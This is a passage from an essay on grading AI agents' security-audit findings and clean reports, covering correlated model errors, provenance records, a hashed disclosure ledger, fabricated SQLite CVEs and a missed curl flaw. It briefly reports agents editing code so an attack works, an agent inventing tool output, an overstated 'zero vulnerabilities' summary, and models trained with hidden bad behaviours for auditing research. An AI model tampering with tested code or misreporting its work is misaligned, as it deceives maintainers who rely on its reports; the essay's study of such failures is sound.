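In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs, and two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

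Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and the other two programs in any trio could outvote it. Voting couldn't remove the circle mistake when two programs in a trio had made it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

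Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better, and were right 92% of the time on average. But they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ, the researchers calculate an effective number of independent judges:

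effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For these three judges, the figure is 3 ÷ 2.12, or 1.4. It describes how much independent information their errors contain and doesn't predict how accurate their combined vote will be. Their vote was 93% accurate, barely better than the average judge.

The correlation also means that a second endorsement might add little. Suppose two judges like these checked audit findings and erred equally often on true and false ones. The first endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 92 ÷ 8, or 11.5. But the second judge would be wrong about 60% of the time when the first was wrong, so it would endorse about 60% of the false findings that the first had endorsed, compared with about 96% of the true ones. Its endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. That is close to the 1.5 in the earlier example, although choosing between two responses is a different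 task from auditing code.

Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent. Adding five small open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on this dataset the mixed panel's vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly worse than the three leading models alone. Being different is therefore not enough reason to use a weak checker in a pipeline.

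Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran an experiment closer to an audit, with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same model both found 52 to 62% of the errors that either found, compared with 37 to 46% for reviews by different models. Starting a fresh session made little difference, as Claude's reviews in the original conversation and in a new one still overlapped by 60%. These figures are rough because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. They suggest that changing the model makes reviews more independent than clearing its context does, but that neither makes them fully independent.

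### Agents as filters for false alarms

Traditional code scanners raise many false alarms, and Xiong and Zhang tested whether agents could remove them. Their best combination on a set of artificial test programs was the agent framework SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. It cut the share of safe programs with a false alarm from 98.3% to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 22% of the real vulnerabilities. They then tried the same combination on alerts from real projects. The last column gives the likelihood ratio when the agent keeps an alert, calculated from their results.

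| Alerts | Real problems kept | False alarms kept | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Java programs | 78% | 6% | 12 |
| Real Java projects | 14 of 19 | 10 of 28 | 2.1 |
| Recent C and C++ projects | 27 of 28 | 1 of 22 | 21 |

The samples from real projects are small, but the differences are large. At least 12 of the 22 false alarms in C and C++ were reports of unused variables, which the agent could disprove by finding where the program used them. In the artificial programs, the agent kept nearly all the injection flaws but dismissed 77% of the weak cryptography cases. A team therefore can't use the same likelihood ratio for every finding that an agent checks.

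These ratios also don't show what a second agent would add. Xiong and Zhang examined 59 false alarms that both SWE-agent and another framework, OpenHands, had failed to dismiss. If the two had erred independently, their separate error rates would predict only 12 to 30 such cases, depending on the model. Many of the shared failures involved cryptography, so the agents may have failed together because some alerts are hard for everyone. Whatever the cause, the second agent's agreement adds little evidence that an alert is real.

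A model's recheck of its own findings can be even less reliable. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model recheck its findings in a separate session. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 34.5% of the security findings it kept failed later review or remained unproven. The models also rejected many true findings. Later review judged 680 of the 1,232 rejected reports true and 541 false. Many of the 680 duplicated findings that the same model had kept, so fewer than 680 distinct problems were lost. But a pipeline that deleted everything its model rejected would still lose real flaws.

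### Debate between agents

Some systems have agents debate instead of voting separately. In *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), three agents with different styles of reasoning examine the code on their own and debate only if they disagree. Debate can help when one agent brings up a fact the others missed. In the clinic's booking program, an agent might point out that the database refuses two bookings for the same appointment. Anyone can then look up that rule, whether or not the other agents change their answers.

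Agents may agree because one of them was persuasive. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that consensus reached only through persuasion "adds confidence without adding evidence". If all the debaters run on one model, *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) regards the exchange as closer to self-critique than to real debate. A pipeline should therefore record each agent's verdict before the debate begins. If nine agents change their verdicts after reading the tenth's argument, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that argument.

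Telling an agent to refute a claim avoids some of this pressure, but as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out, a critic will miss an error that it shares with whoever made the claim. How much a failed refutation supports a finding depends on how often the same critic successfully refutes false findings.

### What makes a check more independent

A team can use its own records to measure how much a second agent's agreement adds. It takes findings that the first agent endorsed and maintainers later judged, then has the second agent check them without seeing the verdicts. Suppose 60 of the findings were true and 40 were false, and the second agent endorses 57 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones. Its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3, regardless of how accurate the agent is on its own.

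If the ratio is that low, more reviews of the same kind are a poor use of money, and new evidence usually helps more. For example, agents can't learn from the clinic's export page whether the gateway blocks outsiders, no matter how many of them read it.

A different method can expose an assumption that every reviewer has made. In the OpenSSL case, the agent that ran the test could see what OpenSSL returned, so it didn't have to reason better than the ten reviewers about what valid padding implied. But tests can share errors too. One of Agarwal's tests of wolfSSL appeared to confirm a leak because it had detected its own calculation instead of the library's output, and running it again would have given the same false result.

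That is a reason to have a person rerun the test and check what it measures. The person should start from a clean copy of the software. They should also decide what result would count against the finding before reading the agent's explanation, because *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* warns that a report can bias whoever judges it.

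## Whether a finding's origin matters once it can be checked

One view is that maintainers should judge a report on its evidence, whoever sent it. If a person reruns a test on a clean copy of the software and the problem appears, it may seem irrelevant whether the report came from a well-known researcher, an AI company or an account created yesterday. The opposing view is that most people who read a finding will never rerun the test, so they need to know where the finding came from.

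### The case for ignoring the sender

Maintainers used to owe people who reported vulnerabilities a quick response and public credit. In return, reporters gave them a rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues that AI has removed the basis for this exchange. He thinks models are now as good as almost any security researcher. Maintainers and attackers can both run them, so an outsider's insight is no longer scarce and secrecy protects users less than it did.

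The bottleneck is now deciding which problems are real. Valsorda argues that outside reporters can't help much with this unless the maintainers already trust them. Without that trust, sorting through a security inbox is about as productive as sorting through a model's output.

A report deserves no special treatment because of who sent it, but Valsorda makes an exception for trusted senders. If a reporter with a good record has already reproduced a problem, maintainers can safely skip some of their own checks. Valsorda offers no data on the reports maintainers receive, but curl's experience suggests that senders differ a good deal, since Anthropic's OSS Scanner identified real problems far more often than earlier reporters did.

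A reader can use the odds rule from the first section to work out when the sender stops mattering. Suppose 5% of one sender's reports are true and 90% of another's are. The first two likelihood ratios below come from the AnyPoC experiment, and the third is an illustration.

| Evidence for the finding | Likelihood ratio | Sender right 5% of the time | Sender right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
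| The agent says it reproduced the problem | 1.1 | 5% | 91% |
| A separate agent reran the reproducer | 15.8 | 45% | 99% |
| The agent returned a canary it could not have guessed | 10,000 | 99.8% | 99.999% |

When the only evidence for a finding is the agent's word, confidence in it depends almost entirely on the sender, but with the canary it hardly matters which of the two senders reported it. A finding that could be checked stays in the top row until someone checks it.

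The table also assumes that each kind of evidence is equally reliable from both senders. This is reasonable for a canary the maintainers planted themselves, but less so for a script the sender wrote, because a careless or dishonest sender is more likely to supply one that only imitates the problem.

### The invented SQLite records

In late July 2026, a newly created GitHub repository published a batch of advisories about SQLite, a widely used database engine, and two other projects. MITRE, which helps run the public list of known vulnerabilities, assigned official numbers, and records from the batch reached the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports that the security firm JFrog audited 55 of the repository's advisories and found that 54 were fabricated and one described a real bug.

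JFrog examined six of the SQLite records in detail, with severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10. The researchers compared each record with the source code of the version it named, then compiled the official releases and ran the supplied attacks under a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks caused a memory error. One record placed the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers didn't add until mid-2025, long after the version in question. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines. A third listed a fix in a release that didn't change the relevant file.

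JFrog gives no comparable detail for the other fabricated advisories, but MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch by 31 July, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026).

People who looked at the code quickly saw the problem. *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite* (Nair, 2026) is a ticket for packagers of the Fedora operating system to investigate one of the records. Less than five hours after it opened, Petr Khartskhaev replied that this record and another were "completely bogus", because the version listed in them didn't yet contain the code.

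The records got that far because nobody was required to check the claims in them. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains that MITRE and most other organisations that assign numbers to vulnerabilities in other people's code trust the requester to have verified the claim. They often lack the money, software or technical details to verify it themselves. SQLite's lead developer, Richard Hipp, says MITRE never contacted the project.

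Someone who found a record in the government database would have seen an official number and perhaps a score of 9.8. The claim came from an unknown account, which would get an F for reliability under the Admiralty Code. The number and listing added no evidence, but they made the source look much better than it was. A hospital or bank that relies on such a database can't test every record, so it needs to see who made each claim and whether anyone has confirmed it.

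Readers can also rely too much on a finding's origin. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) advised readers of new CVE records about SQLite that "you can probably assume they are fake". Only one of the 55 records from the repository described a real bug, which justifies that assumption for the repository but not for SQLite flaws reported by others. A reader who dismissed the whole batch would also have missed the real bug, and if MITRE did reject every record, it rejected that one too.

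JFrog also ran the advisories through an AI-text detector, and all of them seemed to be AI-generated. This is weak evidence that they were false, since nearly every report curl now receives involves AI and most identify a real problem. A particular sender or version of an agent can have a useful base rate, but "made with AI" is too broad a category to have one.

JFrog's list of warning signs has a similar weakness. Two of the signs are that the project's official security page doesn't list the flaw and that there is no link to a fix. Both are also true of a genuine vulnerability on the day somebody reports it. A citation of code that doesn't exist is far stronger evidence that a report is false, and it takes only a minute to check.

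### Why the origin matters after a check

Maintainers can decide whether to fix a confirmed finding without knowing its origin. They still need the origin to add the verdict to the right agent's track record, and to tell whether two reports of the same flaw are independent or came from one model under two people's names.

Knowing a finding's origin also helps people find related mistakes. Suppose the clinic discovers that an agent edited the booking program's code to make an attack work, as some of Cloudflare's agents did. If each finding is recorded with the harness version and the exact code tested, the clinic can pick out the other findings from that version and compare the tested code with the original. Otherwise, it would have to recheck every finding or hope that the problem happened only once.

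### What a provenance record should contain

Provenance is the record of what produced a finding, which version of the code it came from, and who checked it. The table gives an example for the double booking at the clinic.

| Item | Example | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model M, release of 3 October | A track record that belongs to an older model, or two endorsements from one model that look independent |
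| Harness and instructions | Harness 2.3, told to look for timing faults | A leading instruction, such as one stating that the file contains a flaw |
| Exact code version | Version 4.2, commit 8f31c0, no local changes | A function that this version lacks, a flaw that somebody has already fixed, or code that the agent edited |
| Tools run | File reader and code search, no test | A claim to have tested something that the agent only read |
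| Raw output | Complete search log, saved by the harness | A summary that omits an inconvenient result, such as a database rule against double bookings |
| Who reran or rechecked it | A second agent on the same model reread the code, and nobody has run it | "Validated" used for a second reading |
| Later corrections | Probability lowered from 70% to 67% after maintainers rejected five other timing faults | Decisions based on a figure or claim that the auditor has since changed |

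A commit is a saved state of a project's code. Its identifier is more precise than a version number because developers may change the code many times between numbered versions.

The harness should fill in the first five items automatically, because an agent that writes its own record can invent the output, as somebody did in the HTTP/3 report that curl received in 2025. A false record can still be useful if readers can check it. The SQLite advisories named a version, which let people show they were false within hours.

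A reader can use an accurate record to repeat the test and see what information the agent had. The reader still can't rerun the whole audit and expect the same findings, because a model's output varies from run to run.

Corrections work only if readers see them. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296* describes one of the invented flaws and still begins by stating that "a flaw was found in SQLite". A separate statement on the page adds that SQLite's developers have confirmed the record as fictitious and that MITRE has rejected it. A program that copies only the description will miss this correction and pass on the invented flaw. JFrog worries that an AI agent given such a record could "repair" working code.

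### How Anthropic's ledger works

An auditor often can't publish a full record straight away, because attackers could use the details before a fix is ready. In its disclosure ledger, Anthropic therefore publishes a hash of each finding first and the text later. A hash is a string of characters that a fixed calculation, in this case the standard SHA-3-512, produces from a document. Changing a single letter of the document gives a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash.

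Anthropic describes the process, which has five steps:

1. **Write the document.** Anthropic puts the finding into a machine-readable text file. Its fields include the project, the exact commit, the location in the code, the bug class, a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the problem. It also has the times of creation and discovery, the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm, and a hash of the proof-of-concept file. Unknown fields contain "null".
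2. **Publish the hash.** The ledger shows only the document's hash and a commitment date.
3. **Notify the maintainers.** Once Anthropic has sent them the report, it adds the finding's status, discovery date and severity ratings to the ledger.
4. **Reveal the finding.** When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic names the project and the bug class and publishes the original document. Anthropic puts this at 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner.
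5. **Verify the match.** A reader downloads the document, calculates its SHA-3-512 hash and compares the result with the one on the ledger.

The document's fields must be in alphabetical order, with no spaces between the elements, because even an extra space would change the hash.

The ledger lists the severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer separately. If the firm revises its rating after Anthropic has calculated the hash, the finding's public page shows the new rating, marked as revised, beside the original.

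The hash prevents Anthropic from quietly changing Claude's rating to match a maintainer's later verdict. But the hashed document can already include the firm's rating, so the hash doesn't prove that Claude rated the finding before the firm did. Readers have to rely on Anthropic's statement that it records Claude's rating before any outside review.

### What the hash proves

A matching hash proves that Anthropic wrote the report before publishing the hash. Suppose a report blames one function and the maintainers then repair a different one. Anthropic couldn't rewrite the report to name the right function, because the new text wouldn't match the published hash.

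The hash doesn't prove that the text is true. Whoever wrote the SQLite advisories could have published their hashes in advance, and every hash would have matched. To find out whether a revealed finding is true, a reader still has to follow the steps to reproduce it or trust somebody who has.

A hash in the ledger is weaker evidence of a finding's date than it may appear. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. Garrity noted that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by about September, so a finding's listed date could be earlier than its first public appearance. A sceptical reader can be sure only that the text existed by the time somebody outside Anthropic saw the hash.

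The ledger isn't a complete list of what the models reported. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the number of candidates. An auditor could make an agent look more accurate than it is by choosing which findings to put on the ledger. But Anthropic never removes an entry's hash, so readers can at least count the findings it hasn't revealed.

The list of hashed fields omits several useful items, including the model's version, the harness and the instructions. The program has used Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models, so a reader can't calculate a separate track record for each model from these fields. Adding a field for the model version would fix this without helping attackers.

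### Withdrawals, duplicates and corrected totals

When Garrity examined the ledger's 2,736 entries, 245 (9%) were withdrawn and two were duplicates. A withdrawn finding isn't necessarily false, so the 9% is not an error rate. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, the public sees only the hash and the date. Publishing a short reason, such as "false", "already known" or "edited", would let readers count how many withdrawn findings were false.

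The count of two duplicates may have been far too low. In the 2 November update, three of the dashboard's totals fell: findings reported to maintainers, findings that maintainers had acknowledged and findings that Anthropic had reported directly. Anthropic explains that it marked many reported findings as duplicates of its other findings and stopped counting them, along with some withdrawn findings. The earlier totals had therefore counted some bugs more than once, which makes them a less reliable measure of how much the agents have found.

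Duplicates can also distort accuracy figures. If an agent reports one real bug five times, a reviewer could record five true findings, which would raise the agent's precision even though it found only one bug. This is easier to correct when provenance records link each duplicate to the entry it repeats. Anthropic's ledger includes such a link when a duplicate is identified after the finding is revealed and the other finding has an entry.

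Garrity also identified 18 revealed findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. They may have been true of the commit Claude examined but out of date by the time the maintainers heard. A maintainer who knows the commit can check first for a later patch.

Anthropic's rules for corrections are better than Red Hat's page in one respect, because they let readers who relied on an earlier version see what changed. If Anthropic publishes a wrong advisory number, it crosses the number out but leaves it visible, and it keeps a wrong patch date on the finding's timeline as a correction.

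### Where SARIF puts confidence and origin

Many code scanners write their results in a shared format called SARIF. OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata 01* (2023) has detailed fields for a finding's origin but none for the probability that the finding is true. The table compares SARIF with the document that Anthropic hashes.

| Provenance item | SARIF | Anthropic's document |
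|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Name and version of the tool | Not listed |
| Harness and instructions | Tool components, command line and arguments | Not listed |
| Exact code version | Revision identifier and file hashes | Commit |
| Tools run | Commands, times and exit codes | Steps to reproduce |
| Raw output | Captured output and attachments | Hash of the proof-of-concept file |
| Who reran it | No dedicated field | The firm's severity rating, if it has reviewed the finding |
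| Later corrections | Suppressions, with a status and a justification | Marked on the ledger instead |

Three SARIF fields could be mistaken for confidence. "Kind" is the type of result, such as "fail" for a problem, "review" for a result that a person must decide, and "open" for one where the tool had too little information. "Level" is severity, from "note" to "error". "Rank" is priority, on a scale from 0 to 100, and according to the standard, ranks from different tools are not generally comparable.

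The rules connecting these fields make it hard to report a serious but uncertain problem. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that strangers can download the clinic's patient records. If the agent marks the finding "review", the standard requires a level of "none" and no rank. Marking it "fail" lets the agent state the severity but presents the problem as established. "Fail" is also the default, so omitting the field has the same effect.

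Honestly marking a finding as "review" could even cause a platform to discard it. GitHub accepts up to 25,000 SARIF results from one run but includes only the 5,000 most severe, so a finding with no severity could be among the first dropped.

Some developers use SARIF's "rank" field for confidence, although the standard uses it for priority. The source code of *repotoire 0.3.47*, a code analysis tool, describes the field as a "confidence ranking". Another program that follows the standard would treat a trivial bug with a confidence of 95 as nearly top priority. SARIF lets tools add their own properties, so an audit agent could include a probability under a clear name. Other programs would ignore it unless their developers had agreed on what it meant.

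### Report confidence in CVSS

CVSS, the common scoring system for severity, once had a field for confidence. Version 3 included an optional metric called Report Confidence, and CERT/CC's *Report Confidence* reproduces its definitions along with an older set. The older definitions depend mostly on a claim's source. A claim is "unconfirmed" if it comes from a single source, "uncorroborated" if it comes from several unofficial sources, and "confirmed" if the vendor acknowledges it or a working attack is public.

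The version 3 wording bases the grade more on the evidence. Its grades are "unknown", "reasonable" and "confirmed", and a claim can earn the top grade if detailed reports exist and source code is available for independent verification. Read literally, this could cover an invented advisory about SQLite, because the advisory is detailed and anyone can inspect the code. Under the older wording, the same advisory would have stayed "unconfirmed" until someone other than its author supported it. A safer definition would require someone to have checked the claim against the code.

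The arithmetic is a bigger problem. CVSS 3.1 multiplies the severity score by 1 for "confirmed", 0.96 for "reasonable" and 0.92 for "unknown", then rounds up to one decimal place. One of the fabricated SQLite records had a score of 9.8. If an assessor had marked its confidence "unknown" and left the other optional metrics blank, the result would have been:

9.8 × 0.92 = 9.016, which rounds up to 9.1

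The invented flaw would still have been rated critical. If the assessor had left Report Confidence blank as well, the formula would have treated the claim as confirmed.

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* retired the Report Confidence metric. Removing it from the formula was sensible, since doubt about whether a flaw exists doesn't reduce the harm it would do. But version 4.0 has no separate confidence field, so a 9.8 for an untested claim looks the same as a 9.8 for a flaw the maintainers have reproduced.

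## What a report of no problems is worth

The grades described so far all apply to reported problems. When an agent reports none, a maintainer may decide to publish the release, or a clinic may decide to connect the program to the internet. They need to know how much less likely a flaw is than before the audit.

A clean report is harder to grade than a finding. A single working example can prove a finding, but no single test can confirm a clean report, because it covers everything the agent examined. The report's value depends on the agent's recall, the share of real flaws it finds, which auditors rarely know. High precision doesn't make a clean report reliable, because an agent that reports only what it can prove may be right every time and still miss most flaws.

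### The chance that a flaw remains

Suppose the clinic asks an agent whether patients can open each other's records in the booking program. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that such a flaw exists. Let *r* be the agent's recall, here the chance that it finds the flaw if there is one. After a clean report:

chance that the flaw exists = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

The numerator is the chance that the flaw exists and the agent missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the flaw doesn't exist. False alarms cancel out if they are equally likely whether or not the flaw exists. With a prior of 60% and a recall of 70%, the chance that the flaw exists despite a report of no problems is 0.18 ÷ 0.58, or about 31%.

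When an agent that finds most flaws reports no problems, there is still almost a one-in-three chance that this flaw exists. To bring that chance below 5% from the same starting probability, the agent would need recall above 96%.

The recall in the formula has to cover the whole program. If the agent reads only half of the places where the flaw could be and finds 70% of flaws in the code it reads, its recall for the program is 35%, and the chance that the flaw exists is 49%.

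### Why a second run adds less than it seems

A second clean run looks like a cheap way to lower the figure. If the runs missed flaws independently, the chance of missing this one twice would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But the same agent is likely to miss the same things again. Suppose it can never recognise 20% of flaws of this kind and finds each of the others seven times in eight. Its recall is still 70%, but further runs soon stop helping:

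| Clean runs | Chance of a flaw if misses are independent | Chance of a flaw if the agent can't recognise 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| One | 31% | 31% |
| Two | 12% | 24% |
| Three | 4% | 23% |
| Ten | Under 0.001% | 23% |

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, June 2026) shows both patterns. The researchers gave six models the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability that an outsider could exploit without an account. They used five prompts and ran every combination three times, so each model had 20 chances per run to report a known flaw.

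| Model | Found in run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Same result all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 50% | 45% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 Codex | 45% | 50% | 45% | 85% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35% | 30% | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% |

In half of the combinations of plugin and prompt, Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in some runs and missed it in others, so the result of a single run depended partly on luck. Its score was the same in every run, which hid this inconsistency.

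Gemini's figures imply that it found the flaw in all three runs for nine of the 20 combinations, in two runs for one, and never for the other ten. Its second and third runs found nothing that the first had missed. An agent that keeps returning the same clean report may therefore be making the same mistake each time. Repetition helped Claude more. Its best single run found the flaw in 14 combinations, and its three runs together found it in 15.

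Claude couldn't have done better than 15, because no model found the flaw in the fourth plugin, Responsive Lightbox, in any of 90 attempts. The plugin escapes a visitor's input, which makes it harmless, but then rearranges the escaped text in a way that makes it dangerous again. Some models examined the right lines and concluded that the input was safe because the plugin had escaped it. Neef and colleagues suggest that models may also have missed the flaw because it matters only if the site's owner has turned on an option that is off by default.

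Changing the model sometimes helped more than repeating the run. The self-hosted open-weight models did worse overall than the leading commercial ones, but they found the flaw more often in W3 Total Cache, the plugin with the most users.

Four flaws are too few to estimate recall, and the models have since been replaced by stronger ones. Two of the five prompts also made the task easier by naming the type of flaw to look for. The 360 reports contained more than 1,600 findings, so few of them can have reported no problems. But the formula applies to any flaw missing from a report, however long the report is. A maintainer who fixed every listed problem might well assume that the plugin was now safe, even though the report could have missed a flaw.

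### Measuring recall with planted and past flaws

Auditors can't count the flaws that remain undiscovered, so they have to estimate recall indirectly, which they can do by comparing two agents. Suppose one finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, including 24 of the same ones. The first agent found 24 of the second's 30, which suggests a recall of 80%. But if the program also has 20 flaws of a kind that neither agent recognises, the first agent's real recall is only 57%. Agents' errors are often correlated, so this method tends to overestimate recall.

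Testers can instead check whether a tool finds flaws they already know about. Microsoft ran its harness MDASH on StorageDrive, a practice driver with 21 planted vulnerabilities, which the company uses when interviewing security researchers. It also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether the harness would rediscover flaws that Microsoft had since confirmed.

The table's third column gives the lowest true recall reasonably compatible with each result (a one-sided 95% bound). The last column gives the chance of a flaw after a clean report, calculated from that recall and the same 60% starting chance.

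| Test | Found | Lowest plausible recall | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in StorageDrive | 21 of 21 | 87% | 17% |
| Past flaws in clfs.sys (log files) | 27 of 28 | 84% | 19% |
| Past flaws in tcpip.sys (networking) | 7 of 7 | 65% | 34% |

The first bound is the recall at which the chance of finding all 21 flaws is one in twenty. Solving *r*²¹ = 0.05 gives an *r* of about 0.87. Showing in the same way that recall is at least 99% would take about 300 flaws without a miss.

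These bounds account only for chance. They also assume that the test flaws resemble the unknown ones, which is doubtful because whoever planted the flaws in StorageDrive had to think of them, and an interview exercise needs flaws that a candidate can find. An important advantage of StorageDrive is that Microsoft has never published its code, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

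A test built from past flaws uses real ones, but only those that somebody has already found, so flaws that are hard for everyone to find are less likely to be in it. In the networking component, for example, the test used seven flaws from five years of records, but MDASH then helped find ten new ones. The test therefore covered a minority of the component's flaws now on record, and there may be others that MDASH also missed.

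Microsoft also built MDASH's specialised agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their fixes. If these included the test cases, MDASH had an advantage that it won't have on new flaws. Microsoft warns that the results don't show MDASH will find the next 38 flaws in the log component at the same rate.

### The flaw that a clean report on curl missed

The use-after-free that Luna Tong reported to curl in September 2026 gives a rare chance to check a clean report against what was in the code. Its official number is CVE-2026-92392. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, and The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) describe how an attack works:

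1. The victim uploads about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server over HTTP/2, a protocol that lets several transfers share one connection.
2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a response and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
3. curl removes the transfer from its HTTP/2 records, then tries to send the rest of the upload. Because no transfer is registered any more, the HTTP/2 code treats the leftover bytes as a new request. It opens a new stream for them and stores a pointer to the old transfer's memory.
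4. The application releases that memory, but the pointer remains.
5. While shutting down, curl downloads data from the server into the same memory. The data can replace the address of a function that curl is about to call, so curl runs the attacker's code.

The maintainers rated the flaw high rather than critical because the attacker needs exact knowledge of the victim's system and has room for only about 23 bytes of code. These limits make a crash the more likely result. The maintainers still brought the next release forward by two weeks.

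The flaw was in every release from 8.12.0, in February 2025, to 8.22.0, so it was in the code when somebody ran Claude Mythos Preview on curl on 6 May 2026. Stenberg published the full log under the username bagder, as *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06* (2026). The log marks both the main HTTP/2 file and a separate search for use-after-free flaws in shared objects "clean". The summary of the scan's first phase reads "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found."

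One line in the log comes close to identifying the flaw. It states that the HTTP/2 code clears its pointer to a transfer before the transfer's memory is released. This seems to be the pointer involved in the flaw, and the description of the first half of step 3 is correct. But the log line omits that curl then stores the pointer again. Anyone reading only the line of code that clears the pointer would reasonably conclude that the code was safe.

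The scan's first phase went through the code file by file, which may be why it missed a flaw that depends on the order of several operations. Microsoft describes a similar flaw in Windows that was spread over six files and couldn't be seen in any one of them. (Microsoft has an interest in this argument, since it wants to sell a harness that compares files.)

Other AI tools had also missed the flaw, which was in the code throughout the eight to ten months before the May scan. During that time, curl's maintainers had used AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Stenberg doesn't list the files those tools examined, so only the May scan is known to have covered the HTTP/2 code.

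The scan also missed another HTTP/2 use-after-free, described in curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026). It affects versions 7.44.0 to 8.21.0 and was reported in August. A third, described in curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), became public in June and may also have been in the scanned code. These two are harder to trigger in practice and have low severity.

The next release gives a rough idea of the scan's overall recall. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them dating from 2001. The May scan had found one. If all 18 were in the code on 6 May, the scan's recall was at most 6%, and later releases fixed more vulnerabilities. Some of the 18 may have entered the code after that date, and curl is an unusually difficult target, but 6% is still far below Microsoft's results on known flaws.

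A reader who put the chance of a serious flaw in curl's HTTP/2 code at 60%, and assumed the scan had a recall of 70%, would have lowered that chance to 31% after a report of no problems. With a recall of 20% for flaws that depend on several steps, the chance would have fallen only to 55%.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner found the flaw four months after the scan, in code that had contained it all along. A clean report therefore loses value as auditing tools improve, even if the program doesn't change. A maintainer should treat a clean report from an older agent as a reason to run a newer one, starting with the parts where a flaw would do the most harm.

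### What a clean report should contain

The Mythos log is a good model in several ways. It gives the exact commit, the areas examined and the agents' reasons for rejecting particular suspicions. It also records that the agents read about 64,000 of the 178,000 lines closely and searched the rest for known patterns, and that nobody carried out a long fuzzing run. Because the negative results were written down, people could later see which one was wrong and why.

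The summary is less careful. Its headline "zero" covers only the first phase, but the headline doesn't make this clear. A later phase reported a timing problem that could make curl release the same memory twice, which is also a memory-safety flaw.

The log also gives no estimate of recall or of the chance that a flaw remains. Here is how a clean report on the clinic's program could include both:

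| Part | Clean report |
|---|---|
| Claim | In version 4.2, commit 8f31c0, a logged-in patient cannot open another patient's record. |
| Coverage | 192 of 240 pages (80%). The agent could not read the code of the other 48. |
| Recall in the code examined | The agent found 17 of 20 similar flaws that a tester had planted in a copy (85%). True recall could be as low as 66%. |
| Chance before the audit | 30%, because 3 of the last 10 versions had such a flaw. |
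| Chance now | 12%, or 17% with the lower recall. |
| Next step | Get the code of the other 48 pages. If the agent finds nothing there either, the chance falls to 6%. |

The 12% comes from multiplying 0.80 by 0.85 to get a recall of 68% for the whole program, then putting that recall into the formula. This assumes the flaw is equally likely to be on any page. If the 48 pages not covered display medical records, the true figure is higher, and the reader can see from the coverage line that this is worth asking about.

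### Agents that audit AI models

Companies also need to know whether an AI model will behave badly once they deploy it. A model may pass every test and still have a harmful behaviour that appears only in certain conversations. Researchers therefore measure recall as Microsoft did with StorageDrive. They train a bad behaviour into a model and see whether auditors can find it.

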